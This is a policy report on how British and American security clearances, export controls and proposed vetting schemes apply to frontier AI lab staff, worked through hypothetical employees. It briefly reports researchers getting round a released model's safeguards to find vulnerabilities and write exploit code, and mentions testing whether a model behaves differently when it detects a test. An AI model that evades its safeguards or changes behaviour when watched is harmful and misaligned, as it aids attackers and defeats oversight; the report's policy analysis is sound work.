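The American acceptance is surprising because the ITAR require an employer to look for contacts with restricted countries, while BPSS mainly covers identity, immigration status, employment history and criminal records. The note also describes BPSS as allowing access to British SECRET material, which current British guidance allows only in exceptional cases and under supervision. The two governments did agree to exchange information, including private details about individuals, when they investigate diversions, which gives the Americans some way to follow up if the screening fails.

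BPSS is not enough for classified defence articles, and an employee still needs a suitable British clearance under the General Security Agreement. The note is not binding, so a lab should check that officials still apply its terms.

### The Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty

The 2007 Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty removes the need for an ITAR licence when defence articles move within an "approved community" of vetted people and sites in the two countries. The UK government's *United Kingdom / United States of America Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2020) explains the British side. The articles must be for one of four purposes:

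- combined military or counter-terrorism operations
- joint security and defence programmes
- specified projects in which the British government is the end user
- use by the US government

Under the treaty, British secrecy law replaces American export licensing. Unclassified American material is marked RESTRICTED, and Britain protects it as at least OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE under British security rules and the Official Secrets Act. Everyone who handles it at a British company must have SC clearance and a need to know. The company therefore has to obtain clearances for staff who work with material that would require no clearance in America.

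The London subsidiary's existing approval to hold SECRET documents would not be enough for it to join. It would have to apply to the Ministry of Defence, show that it needed to receive American defence articles, and obtain the US government's endorsement. Officials would consider who owned or influenced the company, its record under American export licences, any past violations of export law, and its dealings with countries that either government restricts.

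A clearance does not override nationality, even within this community. If a researcher with SC is also a citizen of a country that ITAR restricts, the company must ask the Ministry of Defence before giving them access. The ministry then consults the US government, which can refuse. Moving an article outside the community requires approval from both governments.

The treaty lifts only the American licence requirement, so the London subsidiary still needs a British export licence to send a defence article to California.

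### The AUKUS exemption

In 2024, the State Department introduced a broader exemption for AUKUS in ITAR section 126.7. It lets approved parties in Australia, Britain and the United States exchange defence articles or services without a licence. Unlike the 2007 treaty, it does not require them to match each transfer to a list of government programmes.

The transfer must stay within the three countries. The American company must be registered with DDTC, and the British or Australian company must be on DDTC's list of authorised users. The exemption doesn't cover some technologies, so the companies must check the list of exclusions first. They must also follow their governments' security rules for anything classified.

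A lab's London subsidiary could therefore receive unclassified military data without a licence if it became an authorised user. The exemption would matter for the lab's own models only if the lab brought them under the ITAR, for example by adapting one to guide a weapon.

In one case, American law explicitly accepts a British clearance in place of a further licence. Suppose Luc becomes a British citizen but remains French. Under section 126.18(e), in eCFR, he can receive classified defence articles without a separate licence if he works for a British authorised user, is in Britain, Australia or the United States, and holds a clearance from one of those countries equivalent to SECRET or above. His SC would meet the clearance requirement. If he were only a French citizen, he could not use this provision, even with the same SC and job.

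The American and Australian letters of February 2026 suggest that companies may not yet be using the AUKUS exemption as much as the governments want. A company has to join the list of authorised users before it can use the exemption, which is a lot of work for a lab that expects only one small defence contract.

### Model weights and remote access

Section 734.20 of the EAR resembles ITAR section 126.18. It can allow companies abroad to rely on a host-government clearance for some foreign employees, if the US already allows the company to receive the technology. The London subsidiary might therefore not need a second licence to share such dual-use technology with a Brazilian employee who holds SC clearance.

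The EAR may not require a licence at all for an ordinary commercial model. Model weights probably count as technology, so giving a foreign employee a copy would probably be a release, but the lab would need a licence only if a specific control covered the weights.

The Biden administration created such a control in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Commerce never enforced the rule and announced that May that it was rescinding it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed the control in November 2026. No published EAR control now appears to single out model weights, so Catrin could probably work on them in California without a licence unless BIS told her employer otherwise.

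BIS can do this through an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a company must obtain a licence for particular exports. The letter can be private and can take effect the same day. A lab therefore cannot tell whether it needs a licence just by reading the published regulations.

Someone who uses a model over the internet sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that BIS does not clearly have that power now.

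### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

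On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It said the company would need a licence to export either of two AI models to any destination, or to give any "foreign person" access to them, wherever that person was located, according to Bloomberg's account in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that this was the first American export control aimed at specific AI models.

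Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It complied but disagreed with the order, arguing that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

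The letter, as Bloomberg quoted it, made no exception for citizens of allied countries or for people with security clearances. A British employee with DV clearance needed a licence, as a Russian customer did. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but under the letter's wording Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the institute's British staff use the model again.

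The stated reason does not easily explain this broad reach. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. One of the two legal provisions Lutnick cited addresses that danger, but Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require licences for every foreign person in the world. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

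Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, those organisations' foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list at any time.

The exception depended on a person's employer, so a British engineer with no clearance could use Mythos 5 at a listed American company, while one with DV at an unlisted company could not. Mayer Brown noted that the letter did not extend the exception to Fable 5, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could, on paper, use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

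Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement, which covered deemed exports as well as exports abroad. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations.

Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also lists four commitments to the government: earlier access for official testers, faster sharing of information about misuse, more joint research, and work on a common industry standard. None of these commitments concerns the nationality or vetting of Anthropic's staff.

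### Was access to the models an export?

Commerce withdrew the directive without settling whether the department had the power to issue it. On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to strike the directive down. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reported that Legion's software team included people in Canada. The licence requirement therefore applied to staff in one of America's closest allies.

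The Harvard Law Review essay expresses doubt that giving someone access to a model releases the model's technology to them. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The EAR's definition of a deemed export also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

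Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused foreign labs of doing this. Someone who can copy much of a model's ability this way may not need its weights. The essay's comparison with object code still seems to me the stronger reading of the existing rules, though a court might defer more to the government on national security.

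If Commerce can treat access to a model as an export, it can require a licence before British staff in London use an American lab's internal models, even if the weights stay in California. Otherwise, it would have to rely on controls over the weights, source code or particular outputs. Mayer Brown warned that, on a broad reading of the letter, foreign employees who develop or maintain a lab's AI infrastructure could also need licences, whether they work in America or abroad.

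### Rules on nationality since June

No general rule on the nationality of AI lab staff appears to have followed. According to Just Security, officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but industry opposition kept the idea out of the 2 June executive order on AI. The settlement with Anthropic covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Commerce could send another lab a similar letter about a different model.

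SC Media UK reported that Fable 5 returned with a "nationality-verification regime". Anthropic mentioned no such checks in its own account of the relaunch and said the model was available to users globally, so the report is probably mistaken.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a congressional committee in July that he expected the government to develop more rules on releasing frontier models. S&P Global (2026) reported his testimony that other departments had not reviewed the June directive. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said that BIS did not need their formal approval for an is-informed letter. Such a letter can therefore cut off cleared staff without formal approval from the Pentagon, whose agency handles most clearances.

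The government has since focused on which companies receive new models. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Under a "trusted partner" programme, approved companies get the most advanced models before the public does, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. The Center for American Progress calls the wider arrangement de facto licensing because companies have little real choice about joining the officially voluntary framework.

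The BIS rule of November 2026 covers remote access to computing power. It requires licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November as the effective date. The rule depends on where the customer company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it does not restrict a London researcher because of their nationality.

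A lab can still prepare for another letter like the one in June by recording which employees count as foreign persons under the EAR, which company employs each of them, and which models they can access. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality within hours, but a lab with these records could at least cut off the affected staff's access without stopping everyone else's work. It could also apply quickly for licences for the British researchers it most needs.

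## Which frontier lab staff could use these channels today?

Few frontier lab staff can use these channels, because a person needs a role on a government's classified project before the other country can recognise their clearance. Most research at the labs is commercial, and a clearance does not entitle anyone to see it. The people most likely to benefit work for a lab with a classified contract and are needed on that contract in both countries.

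### What is public about the labs' staff and contracts

The London offices are growing, but they employ fewer researchers than their total headcounts suggest. OpenAI has about 200 people there, including sales and customer support staff, and City AM put the number of researchers at around 30 in February 2026. Anthropic had more than 200 people in London in April 2026, including about 60 AI safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026).

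Ingham (2026) reported in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that the UK arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025, so many of OpenAI's London researchers are probably on a British payroll. Their employer matters because Britain's assurance can support their access to American secrets only while they work for the UK arm.

The American offices employ many foreigners too. Anthropic had 219 people approved for H-1B visas (temporary visas for skilled workers) between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). Some may have left since, and the figure omits green-card holders and people on other visas. None of these foreign workers can hold a US clearance without becoming a US citizen.

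Much more is known about the labs' classified work for the US. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of these contracts and related papers, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including logistics, military intelligence and combat, and the prototypes became the basis for tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

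Anthropic says it was the first frontier AI company to put models on those networks. It then fell out with the Pentagon over contract terms that would have restricted mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and began replacing its models. A senior Pentagon official told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September 2026 (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Two weeks later, a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

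Anthropic's London researchers are therefore unlikely to join a classified Pentagon project while the exclusion lasts, whatever clearances they hold. Any American colleagues who held clearances only for the Pentagon work may lose them, because they are no longer likely to need classified access.

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work in February 2026. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it promises "cleared forward-deployed OpenAI engineers" to help the government, and cleared safety and alignment researchers to oversee how the models behave. The announcement does not give their number, nationality or location. If OpenAI advertises one of these posts as requiring a US clearance, only American citizens can fill it, so a British safety researcher with Developed Vetting (DV) would not qualify.

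Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a comparable account of classified work for the British government. Some London researchers may well hold British clearances for such work, but outsiders have no good way to estimate how many.

The labs also recruit from intelligence agencies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff. These hires have experience of catching spies, but those who only protect a company's commercial secrets do not need to keep a clearance.

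### Has any government classified a lab's model weights?

Neither the US nor the UK government appears to have classified the weights of a lab's commercial model. In June 2026, American officials used export law to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreigners. Anthropic later put Fable 5 back on general release, which it could not have done if the model were classified.

American officials would also struggle to classify ordinary commercial model weights. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, they can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Weights that a lab trains with its own money, for its own customers, would not normally meet that condition. Nuclear weapons information is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act can restrict it no matter who produces it.

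The Pentagon can run a commercial model on a classified network without classifying the lab's other copies. If the lab trains a version on secret documents, however, officials would have good reason to classify that version's weights, because models can reproduce parts of their training data. The Pentagon already uses versions of frontier models adapted for military work, but it has not said publicly whether it trained any of them on such documents or classified their weights.

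### A test in five questions

A lab can work out whether a clearance will help a particular employee by asking these questions in order:

1. **Is the information classified?** If it is not, a clearance does not help. The lab decides who gets access, and it still has to follow export law.
2. **Which government owns it?** That government decides whether the other country, or a citizen of a third country, may see it.
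3. **Who sponsors the person?** A government body or approved contractor must need them for a specific classified role.
4. **What is their nationality, and who employs them?** The answers determine which government can vet them and whether the other will accept its assurance.
5. **Is there an approved site and an export authorisation?** The person needs somewhere lawful to read the information, and the company may need permission to send or show it to them.

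The table applies the test to six cases. The last column gives the most decisive point in each case, though the person must still meet the rest of the test.

| Person | Outcome | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| British DV holder in London who wants unreleased weights | The DV does not help; the lab decides, within export law | The weights are not classified |
| The same person on an American classified contract | Possible on the British payroll | The US must release the information to Britain |
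| American Top Secret holder posted from San Francisco to London | Can keep access, but usually not in the company's London office | The site |
| UK–US dual national | Can qualify in either country | Which company employs them |
| French citizen living in London | Can see British information; needs American consent for American information | Nationality |
| London evaluator who needs American threat information | Possible for a government evaluator; a lab evaluator needs a classified contract | The sponsor |

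### A DV holder who wants unreleased weights

Suppose part of Catrin Hale's Ministry of Defence contract becomes TOP SECRET, and she passes DV. Her lab has also trained a commercial model that it has not released. Catrin asks for the weights so she can look for signs that the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

Catrin's DV clearance does not entitle her to access the model weights, because they are not classified. The lab can refuse her access and grant it to a colleague who has never been vetted. If the lab does give her access, it is relying on its own judgement rather than the British government's.

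Export law could still stop her, because a Commerce Department order like the one Anthropic received in June would end her access in London even though she holds DV clearance.

Her DV clearance could matter if she wanted access to a version of the model whose weights the Pentagon had classified. The lab would then have to ask whether the United States would release that version to Britain.

### The same person on an American contract

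The Pentagon now hires Catrin's lab to check how accurately a model summarises Top Secret reports, and the American company gives part of the work to its London subsidiary. Catrin already has the right level of British clearance. The main obstacle is that the reports belong to the United States, and American officials may not want to release them to Britain.

If they agree, the American authorities can ask the Ministry of Defence to confirm her DV. Under UK government guidance, DV supports access to an ally's information up to TOP SECRET. Her sponsor for the existing contract has no authority over the new one, so the American authorities must officially confirm that the project needs her.

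The subsidiary's office also needs British approval for TOP SECRET material, unless Catrin reads the reports only on government premises. The American company must get export authorisation before it negotiates the subcontract.

Moving Catrin to the American payroll, for example by transferring her to California, would make things worse. She would then need a Limited Access Authorization (LAA), which covers material only up to Secret, so she could not read the Top Secret reports at all, and these are the most sensitive part of the project.

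### A Top Secret holder posted to London

Suppose Ruth Keller holds a Top Secret clearance and helps run her lab's model on a classified Pentagon network. The lab posts her from San Francisco to London but keeps her on the American payroll and on the same project.

Ruth still has an American sponsor, American citizenship and an American employer. Her difficulty is that she works in the London office. If she has to read classified prompts and answers, she needs approved equipment in an approved room, even though OpenAI delivers its Pentagon models through the cloud. She would probably have to use an American embassy or military base.

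The London office might have British approval to hold TOP SECRET material, but that approval would not cover American information that the United States had not released to Britain. Even if American officials released a TOP SECRET document, Ruth could not carry it to London herself, because British rules allow only diplomatic or military couriers to carry an ally's TOP SECRET papers. An employee with DV must keep a register of those papers.

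The lab may find it easier to divide Ruth's job. She could do the unclassified engineering in London and fly back to America to examine classified results. This would work for a review every few months, but not if the Pentagon expects her to investigate faults the day they appear.

An employee's security clearance does not affect her work on the lab's commercial models. The lab can send unreleased weights to her in London, subject to the ordinary export rules.

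### A UK–US dual national

Owen Price is a citizen of both Britain and the US. If he works for the American company, he can apply for a US clearance like any other US citizen. If he works for the British subsidiary, the British government can vet him for a British contract or an American one. In both cases he needs a sponsor.

A dual US-UK national's access depends more on his employer than on his passports. Suppose he holds a Secret clearance at the American company and reads a report marked NOFORN, which bars release to foreign nationals. If he then joins the London subsidiary and gets a Security Check (SC) for the same joint project, he can no longer read the report. He is still American, but he now works on the British side, and the United States has not released the report to Britain.

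Owen has an advantage over Luc, the French researcher in London, because British officials can usually show Owen an ally's SECRET information without asking the ally first. The British guidance is stricter at TOP SECRET, where access is "likely to be strictly limited to sole-nationals of the Parties". It is hard to tell how this applies to dual nationals like Owen. He may be acceptable for American information, because both his countries are parties to the UK–US agreement. He might have more trouble with Canadian information, because the United States is not a party to an agreement between Britain and Canada.

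Owen also avoids American export law's restrictions on foreigners, including orders like the June directive, because he is a US citizen.

The lab cannot get Owen both UK and US clearances just because he is a citizen of both countries. Each government would require its own sponsor, role and investigation. If Owen mainly needs access to classified US information, he should probably stay with the American company and accept the same limits in London as Ruth.

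### A third-country national living in London

Luc already holds SC clearance and can generally see the British SECRET information he needs for the Ministry of Defence contract. When the contract work becomes a joint project with the Pentagon, he needs written American consent to see the American material.

The lab could ask for that consent or give Luc only the parts of the project that use British data alone. The second may be quicker, but it is impractical if the team merges British and American results in one report. The lab should therefore raise the problem while officials are writing the project's security instructions and before it assigns the work.

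Staff of other nationalities can face a bigger obstacle. Suppose Luc's colleague Meera is an Indian citizen who has lived in London for seven years. She can also get SC for a British contract, because SC has no general nationality rule. However, Britain's published list of General Security Agreements in March 2020 included France but not India, and India is not in NATO. If she needed another government to vouch for her on an American project, it is not clear which one could.

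Both could still work on the lab's unreleased commercial models. A lab may therefore trust someone with its most valuable weights but be unable to show them a routine Secret report from the US Army.

### An evaluator who needs American threat information

Isobel Grant, a British evaluator in London, wants to know whether a new model could help hackers break into a power station's control systems. American agencies have a classified report on how a hostile state tried to do this, and she could write a much more realistic test if she had read it. A biologist who tests whether models give dangerous advice about pathogens could face the same problem.

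The outcome depends largely on who sponsors Isobel. If she works for the UK AI Security Institute, she is in a government department that can request a clearance for her role. American officials could release the report to the British government, which could show it to her if her clearance was high enough and she had a need to know. A report based on intelligence might also require DV and a briefing on that category of material. Britain may use an ally's information only for the purpose the ally supplied it for, so the release would have to cover tests of commercial models.

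If Isobel works for a lab, she needs a sponsor, and British officials will not vet her just because the report might help the lab make its model safer. To be sponsored, she would need a role on a classified contract, perhaps running tests for the institute or the Ministry of Defence. The United States would still have to agree to release the report for that work.

Isobel also cannot paste passages from the report into a model on the lab's ordinary servers, which are not approved for classified information. The government could run a copy of the model on a classified network, but the lab would have to hand over the weights or provide the model there itself. The results might be classified too, and her colleagues could then learn that the model had failed without learning enough to fix it.

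American officials would often find it easier to approve an unclassified set of test questions based on the report. Isobel could use these on the lab's normal systems without a clearance. The questions would probably be less realistic, because officials would have to remove anything that revealed what they knew or how they had learned it.

Cleared staff at the American headquarters could also help. OpenAI's agreement envisages cleared safety researchers, who might see relevant information in their Pentagon work, but they could not pass it to Isobel on their own authority. The agreement also excludes the NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies unless they sign a new agreement, and those agencies may hold some of the most useful information on cyber threats.

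### Using a clearance in the company's own decisions

A lab is free to consider a clearance when it decides who may handle its weights, and the clearance could be useful as one piece of evidence about a person. Constantin reported that Anthropic told investors it has been targeted by people seeking jobs under false identities and expects this to continue. Someone who genuinely holds SC has passed checks on identity, criminal records and finances that would make such a deception harder.

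The lab should not rely too heavily on the clearance. The checks may be several years old, and officials were assessing the risk to government secrets, which differs somewhat from the risk that concerns a lab. An employee with no debts and no foreign contacts might still take model weights to a start-up. Not having a clearance is even less informative, because nobody can get one without a sponsor.

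Requiring a clearance for commercial work would be legally risky. Only US citizens can hold a US clearance, and American law generally prevents employers from reserving jobs for citizens unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. In Britain, a rule that disadvantages some nationalities may be unlawful discrimination unless the employer can show it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lab could more safely count a clearance in someone's favour while giving uncleared colleagues another way to qualify.

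An employer can generally ask whether someone holds a clearance, although some people from intelligence agencies may not be free to answer fully. Under British data protection law, the lab needs a lawful reason to collect and keep the answer, and should tell the employee how the answer will be used.

Checking the answer is harder. Catrin has no certificate to show because Britain does not issue one for her kind of contract. UK Security Vetting deals with sponsors, so a lab with no cleared role for her has no obvious way to confirm her clearance. A cleared American company can look up its employees' clearances in government records, but it has this access to manage classified work, not to decide who should handle commercial model weights.

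The UK and US governments use the channel between them to confirm clearances for classified visits, contracts and jobs. Neither publishes a procedure for confirming a clearance to help a company make its own access decisions, so the American headquarters cannot expect Britain to verify Catrin's DV before the company sends her the weights of an unreleased model.

The London subsidiary may already know about her clearance because its security controller manages the Ministry of Defence contract. The subsidiary should not simply add that information to a general staff file in California. British data protection law limits the reuse of personal data for a new purpose, so the lab should first establish whether it may use the information to decide on access to weights.

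The lab should also be careful how it responds if Catrin's clearance ends. The Ministry of Defence may have withdrawn it because of a serious concern, and the lab might never learn the full reason. But she may simply have finished the contract, in which case automatically cutting off her access to the weights could penalise her for completing her work.

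## What would a vetting arrangement built for AI lab staff need?

An arrangement for AI lab staff would have to vet people for access to a company's models, cover employees who are neither British nor American, and settle what happens to staff if the two governments have a serious dispute. Security clearances do little of this because governments designed them to protect their own secrets.

The most practical option is probably a common vetting standard below the level of a clearance, with each government checking names against its own records. Clearances would still suit the few staff who need access to government secrets. An approved community of companies, offices and people could also remove the need for some export licences, but a single government could shut out everyone in it at once.

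### Extending clearances to more lab staff

The two governments could use the General Security Agreement as it stands if they gave more lab staff a reason to hold clearances. For example, they might set up a joint classified project on protecting frontier models from theft. Catrin Hale would work on it in London with a British clearance, and Ruth Keller would work on it in California with an American one. This would probably not need a new law.

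The US can also clear some people in private companies that have no classified contract. Executive Order 13549 of August 2010 (cited in ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, 2024) created a programme for sharing classified information with state, local, tribal and private-sector bodies. It mainly serves people who protect critical infrastructure, such as power networks, and its clearances normally go no higher than Secret. An agency that regarded frontier labs as critical infrastructure could perhaps sponsor a few of their American security staff for briefings on foreign hackers. It could not clear Catrin, who is not a US citizen. In Britain, each person would still need a sponsor.

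The same officials would make the decisions as now. The US government normally pays to investigate contractors' staff, while in Britain the employer may have to pay some of the cost. If Britain lost confidence in Catrin, it would suspend her clearance and she would leave the project. The Americans could refuse visits and stop releasing information if they lost confidence in British vetting as a whole.

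This option would help too few people. A clearance for the project would not cover access to the lab's model weights. If the lab required a clearance for that access anyway, it would exclude all of its non-citizen staff in California. Government investigators would also spend time vetting people who might never see classified information.

### Vetting people for access to models

The nearest thing to American authority for a different approach is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), usually called Memorandum 11. In it, President Trump directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. These partnerships may include help with vetting staff, sharing intelligence about threats, and joint exercises that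 attack a company's defences to find weaknesses.

The memorandum gives the agencies a task but no new legal powers. They must work within existing law and available funding, and a company cannot go to court to demand their help. The memorandum also does not specify which government records they would search, who would pay, or whether they would help with foreign employees or overseas offices.

The agencies had until 3 October 2026 to develop the partnerships but do not have to publish them, and it is unclear whether any includes vetting. In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). An auditor could examine how a lab vets its staff, but could not search intelligence records about them.

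In July 2026 Khawam and Schnabel set out in Just Security how labs could use the government's help. Each lab would make vetting part of its technology control plan and match the checks to the harm that a person's access could cause:

- For most employees, the lab would check their immigration status and look for their names on government restriction lists.
- For those who query unreleased models or run tests involving cyberattacks or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, it would also review their substantive contacts with certain countries.
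- For the few who could copy raw weights or disable a model's safeguards, it would add a detailed questionnaire, continuous checks and an assessment based on SEAD 4, the American guidelines for clearance decisions.

Catrin, who tests unreleased models, would be in the second group, and would move into the third if she asked for the weights. Luc would face the same checks as Catrin for the same job, although export law might still treat a French citizen differently from a British one.

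Government officials could review intelligence that the lab is not allowed to see and send the lab only a recommendation. The lab would make the final decision, but it would find a warning from an intelligence agency hard to ignore, so in practice the agency might often decide. Staff would therefore need a way to challenge a recommendation, as many clearance applicants can already challenge a refusal.

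American agencies already vet some people below the level of a clearance. RAND, a research organisation, describes the "fitness" decisions they make about contractors and some government recruits, which assess whether a person's character and conduct are good enough for the job. It is harder to vet private companies' staff for work that no government has hired the companies to do.

### The SL5 Task Force's personnel rules

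*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), sets out detailed personnel rules for frontier labs. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from the labs. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a standard of protection that could plausibly stop the most capable state hackers. A lab would give every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on how much access the job gives to critical systems and to the models that need this protection.

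| Sensitivity level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background questionnaire, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | A nondisclosure agreement and monitoring |
| 3 | The same questionnaire, with closer monitoring | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Also giving notice of travel, and needing a second person's approval for critical operations |
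| 5 | As for level 4, with intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems | Also special rules for looking after model weights, and restrictions after leaving the job |

The draft's questionnaire is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form Americans complete for a clearance. The lab checks the answers using private-sector sources it can lawfully consult. It screens people again every 18 months at level 1, falling to every 13 months at level 5. British officials formally review Security Check (SC) only after 10 years in most cases, so a lab that followed the draft would have much more recent information about its staff.

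The draft also limits what a vetted person can do alone. Only someone at level 5 may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A level 4 researcher needs a level 5 escort throughout the visit. Two people, at least one of them at level 5, must approve critical operations on the weights. A dishonest employee who passed the vetting would still need an accomplice or a way round the technical controls.

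A London office could join the protected network if it met the same building rules as the American sites. But Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. Until somebody does, a lab could build a room in London that meets the rules without knowing whether Catrin's British checks should qualify her to enter it.

They also doubt that private vetting is enough against a hostile state. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a draft revision of the screening rule, therefore gives labs two options. A lab could join a formal government partnership, which would give the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority. Or it could use the five levels without the government taking part, though this would work better if the government still shared information.

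Either route would cost money. A lab could start its own programme without waiting for officials, but it would have to pay for the interviews, monitoring and secure rooms. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would include personnel security. Such a programme could spread some of the cost.

### Making one check count in both countries

The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021), the British scheme for companies that supply vetted staff to government contracts, is similar to the American proposals. It sets standards for assessing insider threats, screening people before vetting, monitoring workers and investigating misconduct. The government could adapt it for labs without such contracts and compare it with the five SL5 levels to decide which checks are equivalent.

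No public UK–US agreement appears to provide for a vetting arrangement for AI lab staff. The closest is the Technology Prosperity Deal, which the two governments signed on 18 September 2025. BritishAmerican Business' *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal* counts 27 commitments in it. None of them covers clearances or the vetting of company staff, although two parts of the text come close to doing so.

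The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* sets out a plan for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to exchange staff. It also includes a promise to share effective ways of protecting research from security threats, including by helping companies strengthen their defences. CAISI and AISI could try out a common vetting standard on the staff they exchange before anyone extended it to private labs.

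The deal would be a weak legal basis for vetting because it is not binding and commits neither government to spend anything. It takes effect only alongside substantive progress on a wider economic deal, so a lab should check its status before relying on it. If one government leaves and the two cannot agree on an end date, cooperation ends 180 days after it gives notice.

A better template may be the 2011 exchange of notes, in which the State Department accepted Britain's ordinary pre-employment check for access to unclassified defence articles. The Commerce Department could send a similar note listing the British checks it would accept if it restricted foreign access to an AI model again. The note should cover everyone the British company has vetted to the agreed standard. If it covered only British citizens, Luc and his Indian colleague Meera would still be denied access.

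Officials could agree such a note much faster than a treaty, but could also withdraw it faster. It should therefore have separate rules for a concern about one person and a breakdown of the whole arrangement. If British investigators found that Catrin had sold secrets, the lab should cut off her access that day. If the US left the arrangement for reasons unrelated to her, the lab could let her keep her access under its own rules, unless the Commerce Department imposed an export control.

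The lab could pay for questionnaires, interviews and monitoring, while each government could either pay to search its own records or charge the lab a fee.

### An approved community of companies, sites and people

Under a more ambitious arrangement, the two governments would approve companies and offices, and the companies would vet their staff to an agreed standard. Models and technical information could then move between approved offices without a separate export licence each time. The Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty already does something similar for military equipment. An AI lab could, for example, send the weights of a controlled model from San Francisco to London if both offices met the same security rules.

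The US Commerce Department could probably do its part by adding a licence exception to its export rules, and Britain could issue a matching licence for transfers in the other direction. A treaty would be harder to cancel but would take longer to put in place. Britain and the US signed their defence trade treaty in 2007, and it did not take effect until 2012.

The exception would currently remove few restrictions, because no published American control appears to apply specifically to model weights. Its main benefit would be to protect members from another order like the one that cut off Anthropic's foreign staff in June. For that protection to work, Commerce would have to promise not to override the exception by private letter.

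The two governments would jointly decide which companies to admit, and they should publish the criteria so that a lab knows what standard its London office must meet. A policy proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* calls for published criteria for choosing partners in the American "trusted partner" programme for early access to models. Semafor reported that the White House does not plan to release details of its framework for assessing the cybersecurity risks of frontier models.

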